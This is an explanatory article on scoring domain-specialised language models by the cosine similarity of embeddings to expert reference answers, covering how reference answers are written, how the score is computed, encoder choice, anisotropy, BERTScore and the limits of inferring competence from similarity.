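# Scoring specialised language models by embedding similarity to expert answers

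## What a similarity score compares

Embedding similarity is an automated way to grade a language model's written answers. An expert writes a question and an answer, and the language model answers the same question. A second model, the encoder, turns each answer into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the evaluator calculates how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Each question gets a score of at most 1, and the language model's overall score is the average across all questions. Researchers who adapt language models to a single scientific field use this method to test whether the adaptation worked.

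The similarity score measures how alike two texts are, but the researchers want to know how good their model is at fusion physics or climate science. Most of the method's problems come from using text similarity to estimate that ability.

### Specialised models and their answers

A domain-specialised model is a language model adapted to one field, either by training it further or by connecting it to a collection of the field's documents. Further training often means continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished general-purpose model on raw text from the field so that it picks up the terminology and the usual patterns of argument. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) describes a model built this way for inertial confinement fusion, the kind of fusion that squeezes a small fuel capsule until it ignites. The researchers trained an open 49-billion-parameter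 model on about 1.3 million scientific documents, or some 17 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then fine-tuned it on examples of reasoning and instruction-following to restore general abilities.

Developers can also skip the raw text and only fine-tune the model on a curated set of instructions and good responses. *ADEPT* (2025) lists this among the alternatives to continued pretraining, along with retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged. A retrieval system searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. *Materials Dual-Source Knowledge Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Local Large Language Models in Photocatalysts* presents such a system for materials that use light to drive chemical reactions. It can run entirely on a laboratory's own machines, which helps when the data are confidential. A few groups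 instead train a model for their field from scratch, but according to *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), this requires more than 100 billion tokens of the field's text.

Developers of a specialised model have to show that it answers the field's questions better than it did before specialisation, or better than a general model does. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but leave out most of what a scientist would want from such a system. Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* that most astronomy tests rely on multiple choice or something close to it, which leaves explanations and intermediate steps largely untested. So evaluators ask open questions, and the answers are paragraphs that somebody has to grade.

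The simplest automatic grader is exact match, which checks whether the model's answer is the same string of characters as a stored one. This works well for a name or a category label. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) describes how it fails on longer answers, because an answer that differs by a single character counts as completely wrong. One of the paper's examples is a question about the estimated number of plant species in the Amazon region. The stored answer is "40,000" and the model's answer is "tens of thousands". Exact match gives this no credit, though a human marker would give some. Even a fill-in-the-blank question can have several good answers, which is why the climate-science benchmark in *ClimaQA* (2024) supplements exact match with embedding similarity. Exact match is useless for whole paragraphs, because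 competent scientists would word the same answer differently, and even the one who wrote the stored answer would not reproduce it exactly a week later.

The expert labour goes into the stored answer, called the reference answer. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), for instance, specialists with at least five years' experience wrote the first drafts, and at least two other experts reviewed each one for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The target length was 150 to 400 words. No model will reproduce a text like that word for word, so the grader has to compare meanings.

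### Encoders, embeddings and the angle between them

The sentences "The bird is bathing in the sink" and "Birdie is washing itself in the water basin" share only the words "the", "is" and "in", yet they describe the same scene. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), a public contest in measuring closeness of meaning, uses the pair to illustrate the top of a scale from 0 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (the same meaning). A useful grader of free-text answers has to give this pair a high mark.

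An encoder is a neural network that takes in a text and outputs an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same however long the text is. It relies on an old principle in linguistics that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. "Sink" and "basin", for example, both occur near "taps", "water" and "washing". A network trained on enough text will therefore assign them similar numbers, without anyone labelling them as near-synonyms.

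Many later evaluations use the version of this method described in *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019). The network splits a sentence into tokens and computes a list of numbers for each token that depends on the surrounding words. By default, it averages these lists into one list for the whole sentence. To make the averages comparable, Reimers and Gurevych trained the network further on pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. After this training, sentences with similar meanings should have similar averages.

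The closeness of two embeddings is usually measured by cosine similarity. Picture each embedding as an arrow starting from a common point. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the arrows make no difference. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but the angle works in the same way.

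The encoder is a separate model from the one under test. In the usual set-up it receives only the two answers, without the question or a list of facts to check them against. The grading therefore relies on the reference answer alone for any judgement of what is true.

### Why evaluators choose it

Embedding similarity is one of several ways to grade a paragraph. Word overlap counts the words or phrases that the model's answer shares with the reference answer. In expert rating, a specialist reads and marks each answer. A judge model is a language model that grades the answer, usually with access to the reference answer. A rubric lists the points a good answer should contain, and a person or a judge model marks each as met or not met.

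Expert rating is the standard that automatic methods try to approximate, but it is expensive. A team that tests its model on 200 questions at each of twenty stages of training would have 4,000 paragraphs to rate. A fusion physicist is unlikely to read them all, and even less likely to read another 4,000 after the training data changes. Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, a guide for developers, calls human grading slow and expensive and advises avoiding it where possible.

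Scoring with embeddings needs no further work from the expert once the reference answers exist. Risch and colleagues note that the evaluator can compute the embeddings of the reference answers once and reuse them for every model. Scoring each new model answer then takes one pass through the encoder and a little arithmetic. The saving in computation grows quickly when an evaluator compares many texts with each other. For 10,000 sentences, Reimers and Gurevych calculate that comparing every pair takes 49,995,000 passes through a network that processes both sentences together, but only 10,000 through an encoder that processes each sentence separately.

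The score is also repeatable, because the same encoder gives the same number for the same two texts, apart from rounding. Human markers get tired, change their minds and disagree with one another about what deserves half a mark, and a judge model's grades can shift with the wording of its instructions. If an evaluator publishes the answers and names the exact version of the encoder, others can recompute the score. An encoder can also run on a local machine, so a team with confidential documents doesn't have to send its model's answers anywhere.

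Tolerance of paraphrase matters in science because two specialists can explain the same mechanism in different vocabulary and in a different order, one with a formula and the other in words. Word-overlap scoring penalises an explanation for being worded differently from the reference answer, and an encoder offers a way to avoid this. It also gives a graded score, so an answer that improves from vague to nearly right can score higher, whereas a pass-or-fail mark would stay at "fail".

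Beyond these conveniences, there is a decent argument in principle for scoring by similarity. If the reference answer is right and the model's answer means the same thing, the model's answer is right too. It follows that a perfect comparison of meaning would never pass a wrong answer as equivalent to a right one, and it would require no knowledge of the field. Real encoders only approximate this, but an encoder that scores some answers somewhat too high and others somewhat too low will do little harm to an average over several hundred questions. Anthropic makes a similar tradeoff when it recommends many questions with slightly noisier automatic grading over a few graded by hand. This defence depends on the errors going in different directions, because if the encoder scores the same kind of wrong answer too high every time, adding questions won't help.

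AI companies give different advice on what the method is for. OpenAI recommends text-similarity graders, with cosine similarity as one option, for a case almost identical to this one, in which responses are open-ended and experts have written paragraph-length reference answers. Anthropic's guide suggests cosine similarity for the more modest purpose of checking consistency. If customers ask a chatbot about the returns policy in several different ways, for example, the evaluator can measure whether the replies resemble each other. Resemblance is enough to show that answers are consistent, but not that they are correct.

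### From 0.71 to a claim about competence

Suppose a team writes: "Our model scored 0.71, so it is more accurate." An immediate question is what it is more accurate than, since 0.71 means little until there is a second score from the same questions and the same encoder. But suppose the team has one, and it is lower. The claim still rests on a chain of inference:

1. The model answers and the reference answers are close as texts.
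2. So their meanings agree.
3. So the model answers are right.
4. So the model is competent in the field.

Each of these steps needs its own evidence, because none follows automatically from the one before it. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) describes the general assumption that greater similarity to a human-written reference is a sign of better quality. Papers often rely on this assumption without justifying it further.

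Inferring that two texts mean the same thing because their embeddings are close depends on how well the encoder separates meaning from topic. Texts about the same subject tend to appear in similar contexts whether or not they agree. Cer and colleagues distinguish relatedness from similarity, noting that "night" and "day" are highly related but not particularly similar. Their scale gives only 1 out of 5 to a pair in which a woman plays the violin and a young lady enjoys listening to the guitar, because the sentences share a topic but little else. In a test of a specialised model, the model answer and the reference answer respond to the same question, so they also share a topic. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that this particular encoder can distinguish "same claim" from "same topic" in texts of the relevant kind. Good performance on one-line captions of everyday scenes doesn't show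 how an encoder will handle 300 words on plasma instabilities.

A model answer that means the same as the reference answer is right only if the reference is right. If the expert made a mistake, or the field has since moved on, a model that gives the same wrong answer will still score well. Agreement also comes in degrees. A score of 0.71 leaves room for a good deal of difference, and it doesn't show whether that difference is one of style or a wrong sign in an equation. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer either. *Response drift across frontier large language models* concedes that an open question may have several valid answers and that one expert's text can't cover them all. A direct test would be to have specialists mark a sample of the model answers right or wrong, without seeing the similarity scores, and then check whether the answers marked right have higher scores.

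Even with perfect grading, inferring competence from correct answers would be a problem. The inference needs its own justification, because a hundred correct answers show only how a model did on those hundred questions. Competence is what social scientists call a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) puts it. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) draws a parallel with psychological testing, where the score is distinct from the trait that the psychologist infers from it.

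Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break such a test into four parts that can each go wrong: the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim at the end. In one of their examples, the task fails even though the metric works perfectly. Problems from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model could solve every one of them and still go wrong on larger numbers. The equivalent for a specialised model is a question set that covers only textbook definitions, or one in which no question requires knowledge from two subfields at once. Evaluators can look for support for the claim by checking that the score correlates more strongly with other tests of the same ability than with tests of unrelated abilities. They should also search the training documents for the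 test questions and their answers. With 1.3 million papers in the training set, some of the answers may well be included, and a model that has memorised them can score high without being able to answer a physicist's new questions.

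## Writing the questions and the expert answers

A similarity score can be evidence of correctness only if the questions and reference answers are good. Later calculations cannot correct for a vague question or a reference answer that misses the point.

### Who writes the questions, and how many

Question writers need to know the field well enough to recognise a good answer, but they should ask questions that real users would ask the model. In *Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis*, Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues (2024) tried to meet both requirements with ALDbench, a set of 70 open questions on atomic layer deposition. This technique grows very thin films by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Six specialists independently wrote questions that a researcher or graduate student new to a process might ask an AI assistant. The team edited the questions only to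 make sure that each one asked a single thing and had a verifiable answer.

Experts tend to write about what they work on. Ten of the 70 questions concern one material, molybdenum disulfide, and the paper acknowledges that the set reflects its authors' specialities and doesn't cover the whole field. A team that wants to claim its model is competent across a field should list the subfields and set a quota of questions for each before anyone starts writing.

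A language model can also draft the questions. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write 675 questions and answers about hospital patients, and physicians reviewed every pair. The physicians judged 84% of the questions clinically relevant but only 73% realistically phrased. Using a model to draft the reference answers is riskier when scoring relies on embedding similarity, because those answers probably share habits of style with the answers being scored, which would raise the scores without making the scored answers any more correct.

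Experts other than the writer should review each question. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation method from Argonne National Laboratory, for which 140 researchers wrote and reviewed multiple-choice questions. On the 144 questions with more than one review, only 61% of reviewers agreed about whether to accept the question. The team concluded that each question ideally needs three reviewers, and that finding the right specialist for a difficult topic is harder than getting the question written.

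Test sets vary a lot in size. The preprint of *Materials Dual-Source Knowledge Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Local Large Language Models in Photocatalysts* used 12 questions, and *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes a test on graphene synthesis that used 20. Cahoon and colleagues kept 508 of their 675 questions. Adding questions makes the average score more precise, because its random error shrinks with the square root of their number. If the scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the average is about 0.03 with 12 questions and about 0.007 with 200. But more questions also take more of the experts' time. At half an hour per answer, three experts answering 70 questions each will spend a total of 105 hours. Near-duplicates are a poor way to enlarge the set, because twenty rewordings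 of one question add little information to the original.

### Question types and answer length

Some questions ask for a fact, such as how much magnesium oxide a deposition cycle adds at 200 °C. *NaturalReasoning* (2025), which presents a collection of 2.8 million questions, reports that one-word reference answers usually go with numerical, factual or definitional questions, and long ones with questions that call for analysis. If the whole answer is one number, writing it as a paragraph only adds words that a model's answer can match even when its number is wrong. It's better to check such answers against the stored value and report them separately.

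Laboratory users want answers to questions about procedure ("How do I grow zinc oxide?"), but several recipes may be right. The writer can narrow the choice by naming the starting materials and the temperature, or collect several reference answers. Questions about causes suit embedding similarity best. For example, ALDbench includes a question about why a common aluminium compound reacts with water but barely with oxygen gas. The answer takes several sentences, so it can be paraphrased in ways that embeddings are meant to handle. Cross-domain questions, which require knowledge from two or more fields, need their own label so that the evaluator can report them separately.

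Difficulty and specificity are also worth recording. The ALDbench experts rated every question on both, and the two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.12), so an easy question can need a very precise answer. The experts also disagreed considerably about which questions were hard. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues attribute this to how specialised researchers become, even within one technique.

The question should determine the length of the reference answer. Under the grading rule in *EmbGen* (2026), the required parts of the reference answer depend on the question, and anything else is usually secondary. If someone asks how a person died, the cause of death is required but the story around it isn't. Extra facts in a model's answer also count as differences from the reference, even when they are true. Cahoon and colleagues found that models included many facts missing from the reference answers,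 but in a sample of 50 queries, 99.2% of the facts in the model answers were faithful to the patient's record. The simplest precaution is to give the model and the experts the same word limit.

### One expert answer or several

With a single reference answer, the test partly measures whether the model made the same choices as one expert. To see how much this matters, Cahoon and colleagues looked for other valid answers to 100 of their questions, and physicians confirmed at least one for 87 of the questions. The team then rescored each model's answers against whichever valid reference matched best. On average, the share of reference facts in an answer rose by 0.12. Some rise was inevitable, because the best of several scores can't be lower than the original one. The changes in ranking are more informative. The best and worst systems kept their places, but another moved from tenth to fourth.

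The alternative answers came from reading the question more narrowly, for instance as limited to a certain period or aspect of the illness. So some of the variety among right answers comes from what the question leaves open, and the writer can remove it by wording the question more precisely.

In *MORQA* (2025), Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues assembled medical questions in English and Chinese, many with two to four or more answers by medical professionals. They also collected 16,041 expert judgements of answers by AI systems, to see which automatic metrics agreed with the experts. They tested BERTScore, which uses embeddings to match two texts token by token and is closely related to whole-answer cosine similarity, which they didn't test.

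In one experiment, researchers held back one of three expert answers to each question about wound care and scored it against the other two, as if a model had written it. These expert answers got a BERTScore of 0.663. Answers by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 0.664 when scored against all three expert answers. Human judges rated the experts' answers higher, giving them 0.975 out of 1 and GPT-4o's 0.863. On the Chinese version, the human marks were even further apart, at 0.975 and 0.661, but the BERTScores were again almost equal. GPT-4o's answers were compared with three references and the experts' with only two, which may have slightly favoured GPT-4o, but that hardly explains nearly equal BERTScores when the human marks differ so much.

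Any team with two expert answers per question can repeat this experiment by scoring one expert's answers against the other's. If the experts' answers score an average of 0.68 against each other, a model that scores 0.71 is already at least as close to an expert's answers as another expert is. A further rise may only mean that the model imitates one person's text more closely.

Yim and colleagues conclude that judge models generally match expert opinion better than the older metrics do, but their figures are mixed. On the English questions, BERTScore's average correlation with the experts' overall ratings ranged from 0.20 to 0.41 across the three collections, while those of three large judge models ranged from 0.34 to 0.43. The gap was wide for wound care and almost absent for general health questions. In Chinese doctor–patient conversations, BERTScore correlated better with the experts' ratings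 than the judges did, possibly because the answers were short.

Adding reference answers helped only in some cases. For wound care, the correlation between GPT-4o's grades and the experts' ratings rose from 0.32 with one reference to 0.38 with three. For skin conditions, it fell from 0.42 to 0.38. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) also reports small gains for judge models, whose accuracy rose from 81.4% with one reference to 82.2% with three and 82.3% with five. This evidence is indirect because it concerns judges, not encoders. Still, two experts per question looks like a sensible minimum, since it also yields the expert-against-expert score. A third is worth paying for mainly on procedural questions.

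The experts should write without seeing each other's answers. *XDomainBench* (2026) stores three reference answers for each open question, but language models wrote them all, and models with similar training can easily make the same mistake in all three. The evaluator must also decide how to combine the references. Averaging the similarities penalises an answer that follows one expert's valid approach and ignores the others. Taking the highest similarity avoids this but tends to raise scores on questions with more references, so each question should have the same number. For questions that ask for examples, *IslamicTurathBench* (2026) has a neater format, in which the reference is a list and any one item, or any stated number of them, counts as a full answer.

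### Experts as graders

ALDbench uses no reference answers. Seven specialists read GPT-4o's answers and rated each from 1 to 5 on overall quality, specificity, relevance and accuracy, producing 236 reviews. The model averaged 3.9 for accuracy but 3.6 for specificity. Those scores are now dated, but the separate scales revealed a weakness that a single score would hide. Some answers were correct but too vague to use, such as a range of growth rates where the expert expected a precise value. The reviewers also found at least five suspected fabrications. In one, GPT-4o proposed two fluorine-containing gases for growing magnesium fluoride, although the reviewers could find no such process in the literature.

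The drawback is the effort required for repeated expert grading. Yanguas-Gil, writing about ALDbench two years later, says that its reliance on human reviewers has limited the scale of such tests. He still recommends starting the evaluation of a model for materials synthesis with an expert-reviewed set of open questions.

Open questions are one of four kinds of test in EAIRA. Multiple-choice questions test factual knowledge quickly. In lab-style experiments, an expert works through a real research problem with several models and assesses every response. In field-style experiments, software analyses thousands of researchers' everyday exchanges with AI systems. The first three lab-style experiments took about 20 hours of interaction and produced about 250 pages of material, which is too much work to repeat after every training run. ALDbench belongs to the open-question part, where Cappello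 and colleagues wanted human graders because embedding methods seemed ill-suited to skills such as transferring a process from one reactor to another. A team that uses embeddings can still have experts grade a sample of answers on the four ALDbench scales.

### Keeping the references independent of the model's sources

In a small field, the people qualified to write reference answers often also wrote the relevant papers. If a retrieval system searches those papers, it can pass an expert's own sentences to the model, which repeats them. The model's answer then resembles the reference partly because both have the same author. A general model without access to the papers might give an equally good explanation and score lower.

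The evaluator can look for shared phrasing by searching the collection for long word sequences from the reference answers, and by computing how similar each reference is to the passages the system retrieves. *HPC-LLM* (2026) compares each answer from a computing-support assistant with the top three documents retrieved for it, and treats similarity as a sign of relevance. Similarity between a reference and the retrieved passages is instead a warning sign. For a more direct check, the evaluator can ask an expert with no papers in the collection to answer some of the questions, then score the existing model answers against these new references. If the retrieval system loses much of its lead over the general model, shared phrasing probably accounted for some of that lead.

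Memorised test questions are the other threat to independence. All 70 ALDbench questions appear in the paper, so any model trained since December 2024 may have seen them. Cappello and colleagues plan to keep a large part of their new multiple-choice questions private, for example about 70%. Outsiders usually can't search a model's training documents, so they need fresh questions of the same kind to check for memorisation. A large fall in score on the new set suggests that the model had memorised parts of the old one. The new questions might also be harder, so the evaluator should run a model that predates both sets to see whether its score falls too. Cahoon and colleagues generated a new set from hospital admissions two years later than the originals. The average share of facts recalled by the model they tested fell only from 0.73 to 0.70, which suggests that memorisation contributed little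 to the original score.

### Splitting a reference answer into claims

Consider this question about atomic layer deposition: "Once the growth per cycle has levelled off, why doesn't a longer dose of the first gas make the film grow faster?" An expert might write:

> The first gas, the precursor, reacts only with certain sites on the surface. Once all of them have reacted, extra precursor has nothing to react with and growth stops, so a dose longer than that wastes precursor and time. The second gas then creates new sites for the next cycle. The reactor has to be flushed between the two doses because, if the gases mix, the film can grow continuously, as in chemical vapour deposition.

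The expert then splits the answer into separate claims and marks the one that answers the question, ideally before seeing any model answers. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, give critical points a weight of 3, moderate points 2 and minor points 1. On that scale the answer could look like this:

| Claim | Weight |
|---|---|
| **Growth stops when the available surface sites have all reacted (essential)** | 3 |
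| The second gas creates new sites for the next cycle | 2 |
| Flushing must keep the gases apart, or growth can become continuous | 2 |
| An overlong dose wastes precursor and time | 1 |

In Yu and colleagues' scheme, an answer gets all, half or none of each claim's weight, and its score is the sum divided by the total available, here 8. A model that gives only the essential claim has answered the question but scores 3/8, or 0.375. A model that gets the other three claims right but wrongly explains that growth stops because the reactor is full of gas scores 5/8, or 0.625. Yu and colleagues calculate a separate penalty for contradictions, which would apply to this wrong explanation, but an answer that left out the mechanism would incur no penalty and still score 0.625. It is safer to require the essential claim for a pass and use the weights only to rank the answers that pass.

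Splitting the reference into claims exposes omissions in a model's answer, but not false statements the model adds. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) includes a judge design that splits both texts and checks whether the model answer covers each claim in the reference and whether the reference supports each claim in the model answer. This design counts a true claim as unsupported if the expert left it out, so someone who knows the field has to check unsupported claims before marking them wrong.

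## Computing the score

Once the questions and reference answers exist, computing the score takes only a few lines of code. The calculation has seven steps:

1. Delete text that isn't part of the answer, such as a restated question.
2. Count the tokens in each text and check the count against the encoder's input limit.
3. Run the encoder on the model answer and, separately, on the reference answer.
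4. Pool the token vectors, which means combining them into one vector per text.
5. Normalise each vector by dividing it by its length, so that its new length is 1.
6. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. This sum is the dot product, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine similarity.
7. Take the mean or the median over all questions.

Steps 5 and 6 amount to a single formula:

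cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two embeddings, u · v is their dot product, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The arithmetic is hard to get wrong, but the other steps involve choices that can change the result.

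### Preparing the texts and averaging the scores

If a model begins its answer by repeating the question, the repeated words affect the answer's embedding. They may raise the score, because the reference answer probably uses many of the same terms, or lower it by diluting the content. Passages that a retrieval system pastes into its answer have a similar effect, and emojis and formatting symbols have a smaller one. The evaluator should delete all of these by the same rules for every model and keep the original answers so that others can check the deletions.

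A good prompt prevents some of this work. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, tested four language models on questions from Reddit and told them to answer in under 50 words without restating the question. They also removed refusals, which they found by searching for phrases such as "as an AI", leaving 11,515 of 15,000 questions. Many of the removed questions asked about personal experiences or feelings, so refusing was reasonable, but in a science test a refusal is a failure to answer. Removing refusals would raise the average of a model that declines the hardest questions, so the evaluator should count and report refusals.

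Long answers can exceed the encoder's input limit. According to the model card for *all MiniLM L6 v2*, a small, popular encoder from Hugging Face, the encoder cuts off text after 256 word pieces, and its developers trained it on sequences of at most 128 tokens. At a typical 1.3 pieces per English word, 256 pieces are about 200 words, and technical terms take more pieces. A 400-word reference answer would therefore lose at least half its text, and the lost text could not affect the score. Checking the limit takes care because the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, may have a different setting. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, the user luciancap001 reported that this encoder's tokenizer outputs up to 512 pieces when loaded separately.

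The evaluator can switch to an encoder with a higher limit or embed a long answer in parts and average the results. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, embeds each sentence separately and gives more weight to sentences close to the average of the whole text. A sentence with a cosine of 0.8 to that average gets about 1.65 times the weight of one at 0.3. A plain average may be safer for test answers, because the sentence with the essential claim could lie far from the average and get less weight.

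The choice between mean and median can change a ranking. In Krishnappa and colleagues' results, GPT-OSS-20B has a lower mean than Gemma-2-9B (0.9910 against 0.9920) but a higher median (0.9940 against 0.9925). Its lowest score is 0, probably from an empty answer, and its standard deviation is 0.049, against 0.0027 for Gemma. About 28 zeros among the 11,515 answers would produce that standard deviation, and without them GPT-OSS-20B's mean would be about 0.9934. The zeros should count if the model returned nothing, and the median would then hide real failures. If the evaluator's software lost the text, they should be left out, because they make the mean unfairly low. Reading the ten lowest-scoring answers before averaging is usually enough to identify the cause.

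### Choosing an encoder

A network can handle language well and still produce embeddings that are poor for comparison. Reimers and Gurevych compared cosines with human similarity ratings on seven collections of sentence pairs, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the pairs in the same order. Averaging the token vectors of BERT, a language model from 2018, gave a correlation of 0.55. GloVe, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every context, did better at 0.61. Training BERT on labelled sentence pairs raised its correlation to 0.75.

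The subject matter of the training data also affects how closely an encoder's scores match human ratings. In another experiment, Reimers and Gurevych trained their encoder to compare arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. With all three topics in the training data, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.74. When they trained it on two topics and tested it on the third, the correlation fell to 0.51.

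Choosing an encoder for a specialised field is therefore difficult. A general encoder with comparison training may have been trained on very little plasma physics. A language model trained on scientific papers, such as SciBERT, has the vocabulary but no training in placing equivalent passages close together. An encoder with both kinds of training is the best choice. If none exists for the field, the results for BERT suggest giving priority to comparison training, though trying several candidates on the actual test set takes little effort. Each encoder should run with the settings used in its training. For example, BGE uses the vector of a special first token as the embedding, whereas most encoders average the token vectors, and E5 needs a short prefix before every text.

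Scores from different encoders are not comparable. Tacheny ran six widely used encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six put the pairs in roughly the same order as the human raters, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.86, but the same cosine corresponded to different human ratings depending on the encoder. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 out of 1 for one encoder and 0.189 for another, so a pass mark such as 0.8 is meaningless unless the encoder is named.

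Tacheny's remedy is to calibrate each encoder by fitting a rising curve that converts its cosines into human ratings. This reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair from 0.181 to less than 0.08. Some of the gap remained because the encoders sometimes disagree about which of two pairs is more similar, which no rising curve can fix. The converted scores also stopped matching human ratings on two datasets whose raters had followed different instructions. A team would therefore need human ratings of answers in its own field to calibrate its scores. To compare two papers that report scores from different encoders, it's much simpler to run both sets of answers through one encoder.

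### When all texts point the same way

Suppose an encoder assigns the embedding u = (10, 1, 0) to one text and v = (10, 0, 1) to another. The dot product is 100 and each vector has length √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99, and the texts appear almost identical. But if the encoder puts a 10 in the first place for every text, that entry carries no information. Removing the shared part, (10, 0, 0), leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), whose cosine is 0.

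This tendency for the vectors of all texts to point in nearly the same direction is called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it in the vectors that three language models assign to words in context. If those vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two randomly chosen words would be 0. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the average was about 0.6 in most of the lower layers and close to 1 in the last.

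A few entries can account for most of the cosine. It is a sum with one term per entry, so we can calculate how much each entry contributes. In the example above, the first entry contributes the whole 0.99. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated these contributions for real language models and found that a handful of "rogue dimensions" dominate the cosine of any two tokens.

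Whole texts show the same pattern. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared nineteen encoders on seven collections of mostly short English texts. The average cosine of random pairs varied enormously:

| Encoder | Trained to compare texts? | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 0.954 |
| E5-large | Yes | 0.696 |
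| BGE-base | Yes | 0.316 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Yes | 0.018 |

A high average doesn't always mean the encoder is bad at ranking. E5-large averages 0.696 on random pairs, yet no single entry accounts for more than 0.2% of the variation between its embeddings. The embeddings share a common direction, which raises every score, but the remaining entries still distinguish them. Tacheny's results for the smaller e5-base fit this explanation. It gave 82.6% of the test pairs a cosine of at least 0.8 and still ranked them slightly better than the other five encoders did. In GPT-2, one entry accounts for 41% of the variation, so differences in that entry obscure differences in the others.

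Parupudi counted nine of the nineteen encoders as crowded, meaning that one entry holds more than 1% of the variation. The average rank correlation between cosine and the human labels was 0.324 for these nine and 0.602 for the other ten. Removing the ten most dominant directions from the crowded encoders raised their average to 0.417, while removing ten random directions barely changed it. On well-spread encoders, removing the dominant directions slightly lowered the correlation. Because removal only partly closes the gap, replacing a crowded encoder is normally better than repairing it.

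A more basic objection is that cosine similarity can depend on an arbitrary scaling of the vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied simple recommender systems, which assign a vector to each user and each item and predict a user's interest from the dot product. For example, two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If the second entry of every film's vector is divided by 10 and the second entry of every user's vector is multiplied by 10, the dot products between users and films, and therefore the predictions, stay the same, but the cosine of the two films rises to 0.98. Under one common training objective, both versions are equally good solutions, so the data provide no basis for choosing between the two cosines.

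Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models, though they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks. One of their remedies is to train the model on cosine similarity. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained this way. It learned to pick out the true pairs in a batch of sentences using the cosine similarity of every possible pair. The objection therefore applies less to encoders of this kind than to the averaged vectors of a plain language model such as RoBERTa.

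### BERTScore and cross-encoders

A single vector has to summarise a whole answer, so details can get lost in the average. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) introduced in *BERTScore*, avoids this by matching the texts token by token. It has three parts:

- **Recall:** for each token in the reference answer, find the most similar token in the model answer, then average these cosines.
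- **Precision:** for each token in the model answer, find the most similar token in the reference answer, then average these cosines.
- **F1:** 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reference has three tokens whose best matches in the model answer have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, recall is their average, 0.70. If the model answer has only two tokens, with best matches of 0.9 and 0.8, precision is 0.85 and F1 is 0.77. The lower recall indicates that the model answer left something out. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to tokens found in few of the reference answers, so a technical term counts for more than "the".

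"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". Two widely used word-overlap measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second is closer in meaning. Matching by embeddings is meant to reverse that order.

BERTScore also suffers from crowded embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues include a correction. They paired a million random sentences from the web, averaged the BERTScores of these pairs to get a baseline b, and rescaled every score s as:

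(s − b) / (1 − b)

After rescaling, an unrelated pair scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. In an example from the documentation of the software package, *bert-score 0.3.13*, rescaling lowers an F1 of 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Because the effect can be this large, papers should state whether they rescaled their scores. According to the package's page on PyPI, a repository of Python software, the default encoder is RoBERTa-large for English and SciBERT for scientific English, and the package cuts off texts after 510 tokens.

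A cross-encoder takes the model answer and the reference answer as one input and outputs a similarity score directly, without producing a separate vector for either. Each word in one answer can therefore affect how the network represents the words in the other. Reimers and Gurevych found that this helps most on topics the training data does not cover. In their experiment with arguments, the cross-encoder scored 0.75 and the separate vectors 0.74 when the training data covered the topic, but 0.57 and 0.51 on a new topic. This is encouraging for specialised fields, which most encoders' training data covers poorly.

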